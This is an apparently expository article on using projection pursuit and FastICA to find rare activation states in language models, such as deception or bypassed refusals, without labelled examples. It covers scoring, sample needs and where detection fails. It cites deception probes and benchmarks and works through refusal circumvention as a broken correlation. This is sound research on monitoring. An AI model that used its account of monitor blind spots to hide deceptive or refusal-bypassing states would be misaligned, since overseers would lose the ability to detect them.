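# Searching for non-Gaussian projections to find rare, safety-relevant states inside language models

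## Activations, directions and the idea of projection pursuit

Projection pursuit is a statistical method for exploring data with many dimensions. A computer searches for ways of flattening the data onto a line that make it look least like a bell curve (the Gaussian, or normal, distribution). Nobody has to label beforehand which data points belong together. Statisticians developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s for tables with perhaps ten columns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce internal data with hundreds or thousands of columns, and some of this data is relevant to safety. For example, a model may mislead its user, or comply with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. If such behaviour has a distinct internal state, projection pursuit might find that state before anyone has collected examples of it.

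### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of d numbers for the token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, d is 768; in large models it is several thousand. An activation depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so "bank" has one activation after "river" and another after "savings". Each activation is a point in d-dimensional space, and n activations form a cloud of points.

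A direction is a vector of length one in that space. The projection of an activation on a direction is a single number, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. Projecting n activations gives n numbers, and projection pursuit starts from the histogram of those numbers.

The reason to search among directions at all is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store properties of a text along straight lines. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give it a precise form. A feature is any numerical property of a text, such as whether it is a question or whether it concerns dogs. If the features of a text have values z₁, …, zₘ, its activation is

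x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where each aᵢ is a fixed vector belonging to feature i. Garg and colleagues separate this claim from a stronger one, linear accessibility: for each feature there is also a vector bᵢ whose inner product with x comes out close to zᵢ. Projection pursuit relies on the stronger claim. If no single direction reads out a state, no histogram along a single direction will separate it from the rest.

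The evidence for linearity is good, though not uniform. Researchers have found directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal that they can both read and use to change a model's output, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. A search for one particular state needs only the weak version, provided that the state is one of those features, which it may not be. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that encode a position or an angle and fit the additive formula badly, and cites work in which integers lie along a helix. A single direction would capture only part of such a shape.

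### Superposition

Representing language takes far more features than a model has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that models store these features along overlapping directions, which works because few features are active in any one text. Garg and colleagues proved that if a model stores m features and at most s are active at once, a dimension on the order of s² log m is enough to read every feature linearly, and that the dimension cannot be much smaller. The dimension needed therefore only doubles when the number of stored features is squared, but it roughly quadruples when the number active at once doubles.

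Overlap makes features harder to read accurately. By the formula for x, reading feature i with the vector bᵢ gives zᵢ plus a small contribution from every other active feature j, equal to zⱼ times the inner product of bᵢ and aⱼ. Garg and colleagues call this contribution interference. To keep it small, bᵢ must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' aⱼ, but the aⱼ may overlap one another. A feature's best reading direction may differ from the direction along which the model writes it, and a search over projections looks for the reading direction.

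Interference also tends to make the projection onto a random direction look Gaussian, because the direction lines up with no particular feature and the projection is a sum of many small, weakly related contributions. A direction aligned with one rarely active feature gives a different histogram, with most values near zero and a few far out.

### The rare state, and why one might search without labels

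Here, a rare state is a pattern of activations that appears in a small fraction ε of tokens and accompanies some behaviour of concern. The running example uses a hypothetical rate of one token in ten thousand, so a sample of n = 1,000,000 activations contains k = nε = 100 in the rare state. How well these stand out depends on Δ, their distance from the other activations along the best direction, in units of the others' standard deviation.

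The usual tool for detecting such a state is a probe, a classifier trained on activations labelled as showing the behaviour or not. The difficulty is getting labelled examples. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, trained probes on the model GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so the researchers wrote 12 scenario templates and had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, generate matching deceptive and honest dialogues. How well a probe trained this way detects real concealment depends on how closely the scripted examples resemble it.

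Even when examples are plentiful, researchers have to know which behaviour to collect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared deception probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A single all-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight improved it by 0.108, and their synthetic tests suggest that researchers could reach that level in advance if they knew which type to expect. They would not know this for a form of deception that nobody has thought of. Superposition is another problem, because a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other features that happen to occur alongside the target, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes.

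An unlabelled search takes the activations the model produces in ordinary use and returns a list of unusual directions. People then work out what each direction means.

### From Kruskal to Huber

In 1969, Joseph Kruskal proposed using a computer to find the direction that maximises a measure of how "condensed" a projection looks. Jerome Friedman and John Tukey produced a working implementation in 1974 and named the method projection pursuit. Their score multiplied the overall spread of the projected points by a measure of local crowding, so it favoured projections in which points form tight clumps while the data as a whole stay spread out.

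Friedman and Tukey's score was ad hoc. In *What is Projection Pursuit?*, Jones and Sibson (1987) worked out what it measured. For data of fixed variance, the crowding term is smallest when the histogram is a parabola, so Friedman and Tukey had in effect been searching for departures from a parabola, which is an odd choice for the least interesting shape. Jones and Sibson replaced their score with an entropy score, for which the least interesting shape is the Gaussian. Huber (1985) had independently arrived at the same standard in *Projection Pursuit*, a long survey of the field.

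Two small examples show what projection pursuit can do. In the encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit*, Stuetzle takes two clearly separate clusters in a plane, adds eight columns of Gaussian noise and rotates the data at random. None of the 45 pairwise scatterplots reveals the clusters, and neither does principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance. A projection pursuit search shows them clearly. The second example uses six measurements of each of 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them forged. Principal components separate the genuine notes from the forgeries. Projection pursuit, run without the labels, suggested that the forgeries fell into two distinct groups, a division the labels did not contain.

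A safety researcher would hope for a result like the second one, but the banknote data had six dimensions and the groups were not rare. Jones and Sibson say the number of variables is usually between four and ten, and seldom above twenty.

### Whitening

Some directions in activation space have far more variance than others, and a score that depends on scale would mostly pick out those directions. Whitening the activations before the search (Jones and Sibson call this sphering) prevents this by rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance.

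Suppose a dataset has two coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 5, and the covariance between them is 4. The points form a long, narrow cloud with variance 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Whitening divides distances along the long axis by its standard deviation, 3, and distances along the short axis by 1. The cloud then has variance 1 in every direction, and its coordinates are uncorrelated. Now suppose that, before whitening, one small group of points was 4 units from the centre along the long axis and another was 4 units from the centre along the short axis. After whitening, the first group is only 1.3 units from the centre, where ordinary points are common, while the second is still 4 units away, where they are rare.

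To whiten activations in d dimensions, we likewise subtract the mean and then multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. The drawback is that whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, along with any noise in them.

### Why "interesting" came to mean "non-Gaussian"

One reason to look for non-Gaussian projections is that mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian cloud, and whitening has already removed both, so there is nothing left to find in it. Huber's reason, as Diaconis and Salzman (2008) summarise it in *Projection pursuit for discrete data*, is that a projection with high entropy (a measure of disorder) is unstructured, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy among distributions of a given spread.

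The deeper reason is a theorem that Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved. Suppose that n data points in d dimensions meet two conditions:

- nearly all the points have about the same length, with squared length close to σ²d for some constant σ²;
- nearly all pairs of points are close to perpendicular, with an inner product that is small compared with d.

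Then, as n and d grow, the projection of the data on a randomly chosen direction is almost certain to look Gaussian with variance σ², even if the data themselves are far from Gaussian.

The idea of the proof is to fix one point and choose the direction at random. In high dimensions, the point's projection then behaves like a draw from a Gaussian whose variance is the point's squared length divided by d. This Gaussian is the same for all points of equal length, and the projections of two perpendicular points are nearly independent. The n projections along a single random direction therefore resemble n separate draws from one Gaussian, so their histogram is approximately Gaussian.

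Whitening makes most pairs of activations nearly perpendicular, because the typical inner product between independent points is about √d, which is small compared with d once d is in the hundreds. But their lengths can still vary. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that when lengths vary the typical projection is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, which has heavier tails than any single Gaussian. Language models produce enormous activations on a few tokens. Unless these are handled, their length could make almost every direction look non-Gaussian, whatever the direction represents.

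In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) took a million activations per layer from each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base), rescaled them all to the same length, and projected them on 32,768 random directions. The projections stayed close to Gaussian throughout. They also tested directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Projections on these directions were clearly less Gaussian, even though the autoencoders were not trained to find non-Gaussian projections. Liu and Han's explanation is that interpretable directions tend to respond strongly to a few contexts and weakly to the rest.

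The theorem still holds when the data contain a rare state. If the state occurs at one token in ten thousand, only one pair of activations in a hundred million has both members in it, so "nearly all pairs" still holds. The state can therefore still stand out against a Gaussian background, but a random direction will miss it. In whitened data with d = 768, a state ten standard deviations out along its own direction is only about 10/√768, or 0.36, standard deviations out along a typical random one. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, turned the theorem into explicit bounds for fixed n and d, which imply that finding a non-Gaussian direction by random trial may take a very long time. This is why we need a search that climbs towards higher scores.

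A Gaussian histogram does not rule out hidden structure. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that a whole data set is Gaussian because several of its projections look that way. Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, give the example of a simplex, the many-dimensional relative of the triangle. In 1,000 dimensions its 1,001 corners form a rigid arrangement, yet projected onto a typical plane they look like a Gaussian scatter. Large, well-separated clusters are the exception and usually stay apart even in a random projection, but a rare state is not a large cluster.

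### Three separate questions

A state produces a non-Gaussian projection only if it moves activations far enough along some direction, and often enough, to change the shape of their histogram. A slight shift, or an unusual combination of features that are each common, might not do this.

A non-Gaussian direction can exist but be impractical to find. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, study this gap for pure Gaussian noise and determine which histograms of projected data a broad class of efficient algorithms can produce. When the number of samples n is comparable to the dimension d, even pure noise has non-Gaussian projections, so a search can find one that reflects no real structure in the data.

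The search returns a direction and a score, but no label for the state it has found. Jones and Sibson conceded that a non-Gaussian projection need not be interesting, and found that some of the projections in their worked example did little to help interpret the data. In a language model, someone has to read the passages with the most extreme projections and decide whether they have deception, a turn of phrase or a punctuation mark in common.

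## How kurtosis and negentropy score a rare state

The usual scores for a projection are skewness, excess kurtosis, negentropy and some faster approximations to negentropy. All of them are zero for a Gaussian, but they produce different rankings of other shapes. A projection with a handful of points far from the rest ranks very differently depending on the score.

### The three scores

Take the projections of all activations on one direction and rescale them to mean zero and variance one. Let y be a rescaled projection, f its density, and E the average over all activations. Then

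- skewness: γ = E[y³]
- excess kurtosis: κ = E[y⁴] − 3
- negentropy: J = ½ log(2πe) − H(y), where H(y) = −∫ f(y) log f(y) dy

Skewness measures lopsidedness. A long tail on the right makes it positive, and any symmetric histogram has skewness zero.

Excess kurtosis subtracts 3 because that is the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian. It is positive when most values crowd around the centre and a few lie far out. For example, the Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and its excess kurtosis is κ = 3. Excess kurtosis is negative when the values avoid both the centre and the far tails. It can't fall below −2, and *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) shows that a sample reaches −2 only if its values split equally between two points.

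In the formula for negentropy, ½ log(2πe), about 1.42, is the entropy of a Gaussian with variance one. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with that variance, so J is never negative and is zero only for a Gaussian. The other two scores can also be zero for non-Gaussian distributions. The tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) calls negentropy "in some sense the optimal estimator of nongaussianity", but computing it requires estimating the whole density f, which a search would have to do again at every step.

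### Approximations to negentropy

Jones and Sibson avoided the density estimate by assuming that the histogram is nearly Gaussian. Write its density as the Gaussian density multiplied by 1 + e(y), where e is a small correction. To leading order, the negentropy is then half the average of e² under the Gaussian. They approximated e using two polynomials, y³ − 3y and y⁴ − 6y² + 3, with coefficients γ/6 and κ/24. The squares of these polynomials average 6 and 24 under the Gaussian, and the cross term averages zero, so

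J ≈ γ²/12 + κ²/48.

Jones and Sibson admitted that the argument was largely formal, because a search applies the result to the least Gaussian projections it can find, where e is not small. They also favored the third and fourth moments for a computational reason. Those moments can be calculated for any projection from one table of moments of the full data, so the computer need not return to the data at each step. By their count, this saves work in ten dimensions once there are about 100 data points. By the same count, it would take about 19 million data points to save work in 768 dimensions.

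In 1998 Hyvärinen, in *New Approximations of Differential Entropy for Independent Component Analysis and Projection Pursuit*, replaced the powers of y with functions that grow more slowly. His method measures the average of one or two such functions, finds (approximately) the density with the highest entropy that is consistent with those averages, and takes the negentropy of that density. One version is

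J ≈ 7.4 (E[y exp(−y²/2)])² + 33.7 (E[exp(−y²/2)] − √½)².

The first term responds to lopsidedness, as skewness does. The second responds to the balance between centre and tails, as kurtosis does, and √½ is its average for a Gaussian. Another version uses |y| in the second term. Hyvärinen and Oja later recommended log cosh(y), a smooth curve close to |y| − 0.69 when |y| is above about 2.

FastICA, the algorithm most people use for this kind of search, keeps only one such function G, called the contrast function. Its score is proportional to (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])², where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. With G(y) = y⁴, this expression equals the squared excess kurtosis.

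### A small group shifted by Δ

Suppose that the projections of ordinary activations onto some direction follow a Gaussian with variance one. A fraction ε of all activations belong to the rare state, and their projections follow the same Gaussian shifted by Δ. Before rescaling, the projection is Z + ΔB, where Z is the Gaussian part and B is 1 for a rare activation and 0 otherwise.

The easiest route to the score is through cumulants, which are combinations of moments that add when independent variables add. The second cumulant is the variance. Dividing the third by the variance to the power 3/2 gives skewness, and dividing the fourth by the variance squared gives excess kurtosis. Z has variance 1, and its third and fourth cumulants are zero. With b = ε(1 − ε), the second, third and fourth cumulants of ΔB are bΔ², b(1 − 2ε)Δ³ and b(1 − 6b)Δ⁴. Therefore

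γ = b(1 − 2ε)Δ³ / (1 + bΔ²)^(3/2)

κ = b(1 − 6b)Δ⁴ / (1 + bΔ²)².

Whitening doesn't change these values. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2025) proves that whitening shrinks the gap between two such groups and the spread within each by the same factor, so Δ stays the same.

We need numerical integration to compute negentropy, but this formula is close when the groups barely overlap: J ≈ ½ log(1 + bΔ²) + ε log ε + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). The table lists all the scores for a group six standard deviations out. "Moment" is Jones and Sibson's approximation, and "exponential" is the version of Hyvärinen's approximation given above.

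| ε | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Negentropy | Moment | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.46 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 0.097 | 1.04 | 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.0099 | 0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.00081 | 0.00038 | 0.000011 |

Excess kurtosis is highest for groups that are uncommon but not very rare. With Δ = 6, it peaks at 7.7 when ε is about 2 per cent. Above that, the group adds so much to the variance that its members are no longer many standard deviations from the mean. Well below it, κ is close to εΔ⁴, so making the group ten times rarer reduces κ nearly tenfold. In the running example of one token in ten thousand, κ is only 0.13.

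Distance matters much more than frequency. Moving that same state from 6 to 12 standard deviations raises its excess kurtosis from 0.13 to 2.0. The state's spread matters too. Grozavescu and Girolami give a version of the formula that allows the two groups to have different variances. Under that formula, a rare state at 6 standard deviations that is twice as spread out as the ordinary activations would score 0.20.

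The approximations track negentropy well at ε = 0.1 and badly elsewhere. At ε = 0.01, the moment version is about ten times too high. This agrees with Hyvärinen's tests, in which the moment version did very poorly on heavy-tailed densities because it gave the tails too much weight. But his test mixtures had their two centres only one standard deviation apart. For a distant and very rare group, at ε = 0.0001, both versions are too low. The moment version gives half the true value, and the exponential version gives about one seventieth of it.

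Negentropy falls roughly in proportion to ε, but both approximations fall roughly as ε² because they square an average that is proportional to ε. Between the last two rows of the table, negentropy falls by a factor of 12, the moment version by 87 and the exponential version by 95. Squaring does no harm when a search compares directions by a single average, since it leaves their order unchanged. However, a tiny approximate score is poor evidence that the true negentropy is equally tiny.

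All these scores are for the best direction. Grozavescu and Girolami also worked out κ for a direction that mixes the best one with a purely Gaussian one. In whitened data, κ is multiplied by the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between the mixed direction and the best one, so it falls to a quarter of its full value at 45 degrees and a sixteenth at 60 degrees.

### The blind point at 21 per cent

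The excess kurtosis κ in the formula has the same sign as 1 − 6ε(1 − ε), which is zero at ε = ½ − 1/√12 ≈ 0.211 and at ε ≈ 0.789. κ is negative between these values and positive outside them.

When two equal groups are far apart, the overall mean lies halfway between them. Every point is then about the same distance from the mean, so the fourth moment is low. When one group is rare, the mean lies inside the large group and the rare points are far from it, so the fourth moment is high. These two effects cancel when the smaller group holds 21 per cent of the points. At that fraction, with Δ = 6, the histogram has two obvious humps and a negentropy of 0.46, but its excess kurtosis is zero. Its skewness is 1.1 because the humps are unequal. At ε = 0.5 the histogram is symmetric, so skewness is zero and can't be used to detect the two groups.

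A search that uses kurtosis therefore has to minimise it to find balanced groups and maximise it to find rare ones. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) studies this for two Gaussian groups with the same covariance, building on a 2001 result of Peña and Prieto. Linear discriminant analysis is the standard way to find the direction that best separates two labelled groups. In this setting, the direction it would choose is also the one with the most extreme kurtosis. With unlimited data, a search without labels could therefore find the same direction as the best linear probe for the state.

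If we don't know how common the group is, we can maximise squared excess kurtosis, so we don't have to choose between minimising and maximising excess kurtosis. The square is still zero when the group makes up 21 per cent of the data. Radojičić and colleagues recommend adding squared skewness, since the two are never both zero for a mixture of this kind. They found that weights of about 0.8 on squared skewness and 0.2 on squared excess kurtosis work well across group sizes, the same four-to-one ratio as in Jones and Sibson's approximation. In simulations with ten dimensions and at least 2,000 points, the combined score recovered the direction very well, though less so for groups near 21 per cent. Franceschini and Loperfido's *A moment-based projection pursuit index* instead proposes the ratio of skewness to kurtosis for detecting clusters.

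The smallest group in those simulations made up 5 per cent of the data. Radojičić and colleagues also derived formulas for the error of each method as the sample grows, and these apply to any group size. By these formulas, skewness alone generally does best outside the two blind points for kurtosis. But when we put in ε = 0.0001 and Δ = 6, kurtosis does better than skewness. The variance of the estimated direction is 2.6 times that of labelled discriminant analysis with kurtosis, and 17 times with skewness. These figures hold in the limit of a very large sample with a fixed number of dimensions, which makes any unlabelled method look better than it is.

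For rare states I see little reason... 

to worry about the blind point, since a state present in a fifth of all tokens is not rare. Maximising κ itself, and not its square, also has an advantage here: the search then ignores directions that merely split the text into two large halves.

### What one extreme point does

Kurtosis has a weakness: because it uses a fourth power, a single outlier can change it a lot. In a large Gaussian sample of n activations, moving one activation to t standard deviations from the mean changes κ by about (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/n. The next table compares two samples of a million activations. One contains the rare state from the running example, with 100 activations centred six standard deviations from the mean. The other is Gaussian except for a single activation at 50 standard deviations. For log-cosh and the exponential function, the table gives the absolute difference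 between the function's average over the sample and its expected value under a Gaussian.

| Score | 100 activations at 6 | One activation at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0.13 | 6.2 |
| Skewness | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Moment approximation | 0.00038 | 0.80 |
| Log-cosh | 0.00060 | 0.00071 |
| Exponential | 0.00056 | 0.00044 |

Kurtosis gives the single point a score nearly 50 times that of the rare state. The point would match the state's score at only 19 standard deviations out, compared with 46 under log-cosh. Log-cosh grows only in proportion to distance, and the exponential function levels off altogether. Most of the point's remaining effect comes from the rescaling. One very distant point raises the variance, so rescaling pulls all the others slightly towards the centre.

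This is why Hyvärinen and Oja advise against kurtosis. It is also why log-cosh and the exponential function are the two standard choices in practice, according to *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025). The danger is worse in a search, because a search can point a direction straight at one unusual observation. In a test with 256 dimensions, Grozavescu and Girolami pointed a direction at the largest observation in their sample and got an excess kurtosis of 88, where the true value was zero.

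But a function that gives little weight to one distant point also gives little weight to a hundred of them, so a state must be more common to score well. To outscore a direction with a Laplace-shaped histogram, a state at Δ = 6 must occupy about 0.3 per cent of activations under kurtosis, 0.7 per cent under true negentropy, 0.8 per cent under log-cosh and 1.2 per cent under the exponential function. The state in the running example occupies only 0.01 per cent, so it scores below the Laplace direction under all four measures, though it comes closest under kurtosis.

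Slow-growing functions can also miss structure unrelated to tails. Issoglio, Smith and Voss (2018), in *On the Estimation of Entropy in the FastICA Algorithm*, drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian but left out a set of parallel bands. The stripes are plainly visible, and a direct estimate of entropy finds the direction that shows them. FastICA chose another direction, and changing its settings made little difference. Issoglio and colleagues traced the failure to the first step of the approximation, which replaces the true density with the highest-entropy density that has the same average of G. The replacement can be almost Gaussian when the original is far from it. They also cite work by Wei showing that both standard contrast functions fail on certain two-humped mixtures. The mixture used here is an example. With Δ = 6, the average of the exponential function equals its Gaussian value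 when ε is about 23 per cent, close to the value at which excess kurtosis is zero.

For very rare states, a reasonable compromise is to search with kurtosis and then check how many activations produce the score. Dropping the ten most extreme activations along the direction eliminates the single outlier's score but lowers the hundred-member state's score by only about a quarter.

### Refusal circumvention as a broken correlation

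A state can be rare even if no single feature has an extreme value. Suppose a model has one direction that represents whether a request is harmful and another that represents whether the model is about to refuse. The projections onto them, "harm recognised" and "refuse", each have a standard deviation of 1. They normally move together so closely that their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. In one case per thousand, someone bypasses the refusal, so "harm recognised" has its usual value but "refuse" is 1 lower than usual.

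Neither projection reveals this alone. A drop of 1 in "refuse" is one standard deviation, well within the ordinary range, and the formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.001. "Harm recognised" doesn't change at all. Along the difference, however, a gap of 1 is ten standard deviations. With Δ = 10 and ε = 0.001,

κ = 0.000999 × 0.994 × 10,000 / (1 + 0.0999)² ≈ 8.2.

This is more than a group of any size can score at Δ = 6. The score also stays high if the correlation breaks in both directions. If half of the exceptional cases were harmless requests that the model refused, the skewness of the difference would fall from 0.86 to zero, but its excess kurtosis would still be 8.2.

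The result depends heavily on how tightly recognising harm and refusing are normally correlated. If the difference usually varied by 0.3 instead of 0.1, Δ would be 3.3 and κ would drop to 0.12. The search would therefore find little in a model where the two are only loosely linked.

Hyvärinen and Oja suggest discarding directions of very low variance during whitening, which often reduces noise. In this example, doing so would delete the only direction in which the circumvention is visible. Before whitening, the variance along the difference is about 400 times smaller than along the sum, so principal component analysis would rank the difference last.

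## How the search works and how many samples it needs

FastICA, the usual algorithm for finding high-scoring directions, takes only a few lines of code and works well when there are few dimensions and plenty of data. In hundreds of dimensions, it can need more data than anyone is likely to collect, because a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the algorithm should find.

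### FastICA step by step

The algorithm comes from Hyvärinen and Oja. In the form that Ricci and colleagues analyse, it has five steps:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their mean.
2. Whiten them, so that every direction has variance one.
3. Pick a random direction w.
4. Compute w⁺ = average of x G′(w·x) − (average of G″(w·x)) w. The averages run over all activations x, and G′ and G″ are the first and second derivatives of the contrast function G.
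5. Divide w⁺ by its length, use the result as the new w, and go back to step 4 until w stops changing.

The update in step 4 is easiest to follow with kurtosis. Taking G(y) = y⁴/4 gives G′(y) = y³ and G″(y) = 3y². Since the projections have variance one, the update becomes

w⁺ = average of x(w·x)³ − 3w.

In the first term, every activation pulls the direction towards itself with a weight equal to the cube of its projection, so the activations furthest out pull hardest. In a Gaussian cloud these pulls average to exactly 3w, and subtracting 3w leaves nothing. Suppose now that the data are Gaussian except along one direction v, where the excess kurtosis is κ, and that w makes an angle θ with v. Then

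w⁺ = κ cos³θ · v.

With unlimited data, a single step therefore reaches v from any starting direction that is not exactly perpendicular to it. Ricci and colleagues proved that this is also very nearly true of the standard contrast functions when d is large. They also showed that the search depends on the subtracted term, which was originally included for speed. Without that term, the first step gets no closer to v than a random direction.

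The search can find further directions one at a time by removing from every activation its components along the directions already found, then starting again in the remaining dimensions. This is called deflation, and any error in the first directions carries over to the later ones. The search can instead update many directions in parallel and make them perpendicular again after every round. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.fastica*, a standard Python implementation, uses the parallel version by default, with log-cosh as the contrast function and at most 200 rounds.

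In parallel search, two starting directions can lean towards the same target. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, Demir and Doğan, 2026) analyses this problem for a version that processes one data point at a time. Because the directions must stay perpendicular, one of the two has to turn away, and it converges much later. Starting directions that lean towards different targets converge almost independently.

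### Why the start is the hard part

Write the current direction as w = cosθ v + sinθ u, where u is perpendicular to v. The projection on w is then cosθ s + sinθ g, where s is the projection on v and g is the projection on u, which is Gaussian and independent of s. The fourth cumulants of s and g add with weights cos⁴θ and sin⁴θ, and that of g is zero. This gives the cos⁴θ rule mentioned earlier:

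κ(w) = cos⁴θ · κ(v).

For a random w, the squared cosines of its angles to d perpendicular axes add up to one, so on average each is 1/d. A typical random start thus keeps about (1/d)², or 1/d², of the kurtosis. With d = 768, the typical angle is 87.9 degrees and the share is one part in 590,000. (The mean share is 3/(d(d + 2)), about three times as large, because a few lucky directions pull it up.)

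In the running example, the rare state produces an excess kurtosis of 0.13 along its own direction and about 0.0000002 along a typical random direction, where the search starts. Even for a perfect Gaussian, the excess kurtosis measured from n samples typically differs from zero by about √(24/n), which is 0.005 for a million samples. This sampling error is more than 20,000 times the signal at the start of the search, but the signal along the right direction is 26 times the sampling error. Checking a given direction is therefore easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in finding the right one.

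Restarting from many random directions is the usual remedy in low dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction falls within 60 degrees of v is about one in 10⁴⁹. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) shows that the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, even when there are d different targets.

### Where d⁴ comes from

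The update also has sampling error, and comparing it with the signal gives a rough idea of how many activations FastICA needs. In whitened data, the kurtosis update equals the average of x(y³ − 3y), where y = w·x. At a random start, each coordinate of this average has an error with variance of about 6/n, so the whole error vector has length √(6d/n). The useful part has length κ cos³θ, which is about κ/d^(3/2). It exceeds the error when

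n > 6d⁴/κ².

For the rare state in the running example, the useful part of the first step has length 0.000006 and the error has length 0.07.

Ricci and colleagues proved the d⁴ growth for smooth, symmetric contrast functions with bounded derivatives. Their main example is the spiked model, in which the data are Gaussian in every direction but one. Along that direction, the points form two equal clusters blurred by Gaussian noise. With about d⁴ samples, the first step of FastICA aligns w almost exactly with this hidden direction. With between d³ and d⁴ samples, the step improves the alignment somewhat, but the improvement shrinks as d grows. With fewer than d³, w is no better aligned than a random direction.

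So d⁴ is the price of succeeding in one step, and FastICA takes many. By the estimate above, a step brings w closer to v on average once n exceeds about 6d³/κ², and each gain makes the next step more effective. The practical threshold may therefore lie nearer d³. The simulations that Ricci and colleagues ran point the same way. They used 50 dimensions and clusters nearly eight standard deviations apart, with fresh data at each step:

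- With d² = 2,500 samples per step, the search never left its starting point.
- With d^3.2, about 270,000, it found the direction slowly, and its progress fluctuated a great deal.
- With d⁴, about 6 million, it found the direction within a few steps.

Reusing the same data at every step gave similar results, as did replacing the two clusters with a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution. These conditions are favorable to the search because the hidden structure involves every data point rather than one in ten thousand.

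### Better algorithms

Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, needs fewer data points than FastICA on the spiked model. It adjusts the direction slightly after each data point. Ricci and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to show that it needs about d³ data points.

Smoothing the score reduces the number of samples needed from about d³ to about d². At each step, the smoothed version averages the score over a ring of directions far from the current one, which picks up signal where the score is almost flat. Kurtosis gets the full benefit, but log-cosh and the exponential function still need about d³ samples. This is a drawback in practice, because those two are popular for their resistance to outliers. Squaring the score makes the region around a random start even flatter, because squared kurtosis keeps only cos⁸θ of its peak value at an angle θ from the non-Gaussian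 direction.

Auddy and Yuan asked what any method could achieve. In their model, the data are a rotated set of d independent variables, all with excess kurtosis well away from zero (they note that one of them may be Gaussian). They proved three things:

- About d samples suffice in principle, and the error in the estimated directions then shrinks as √(d/n). Their method for reaching this limit needs kurtosis estimates along as many as 9^d directions. For d = 768, that number has 733 digits.
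- Maximising the sample kurtosis fails when n is much smaller than d², however good the optimiser. A direction pointing straight at a single activation gets about d²/n of kurtosis from that activation alone, and the highest-scoring direction ends up almost perpendicular to all the true ones.
- Low-degree algorithms, whose output is a polynomial of the data with degree up to about log d, need about d² samples. Many standard efficient methods fit this description.

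The third result describes how the number of samples grows with d and should not be used to estimate how many samples a particular search needs. The exact bound is d² divided by the tenth power of log d, which is less than one sample at d = 768.

Auddy and Yuan also built an efficient method that works with about d² samples. It tabulates the fourth moments of the data, combines slices of the table with random weights, and uses the strongest resulting direction as the starting point for FastICA, which then needs about log d steps. In simulations with 90 to 150 dimensions and 10,000 to 24,000 samples, the method became accurate with far fewer samples than an older way of using random slices. The size of the table is a serious obstacle for language models. With d = 768, it has 350 billion entries, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bytes each, before any savings from symmetry.

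The next table leaves out all constants and the effect of κ. The FastICA estimate includes a factor of 1/κ², so rare states need many more samples than common ones.

| Samples needed | Method | At d = 768 | Largest d for a million activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Exhaustive search | 768 | 1,000,000 |
| d² | Smoothed gradient descent, or Auddy and Yuan's starting point | 590,000 | 1,000 |
| d³ | Ordinary gradient descent | 450 million | 100 |
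| d⁴ | FastICA in one step | 350 billion | 32 |

The last column shows why people often use principal component analysis to reduce the dimension before running FastICA. Going from 768 dimensions to 100 cuts d³ by a factor of about 450. But in the refusal example, this reduction would discard the direction the search is meant to find.

### Why real images cost less

FastICA finds meaningful directions in real high-dimensional data. Ricci and colleagues ran it on small patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. With n = 2d patches, the score barely moved from its starting value. With n = 2d², it improved from the first step, much sooner than their theory predicts.

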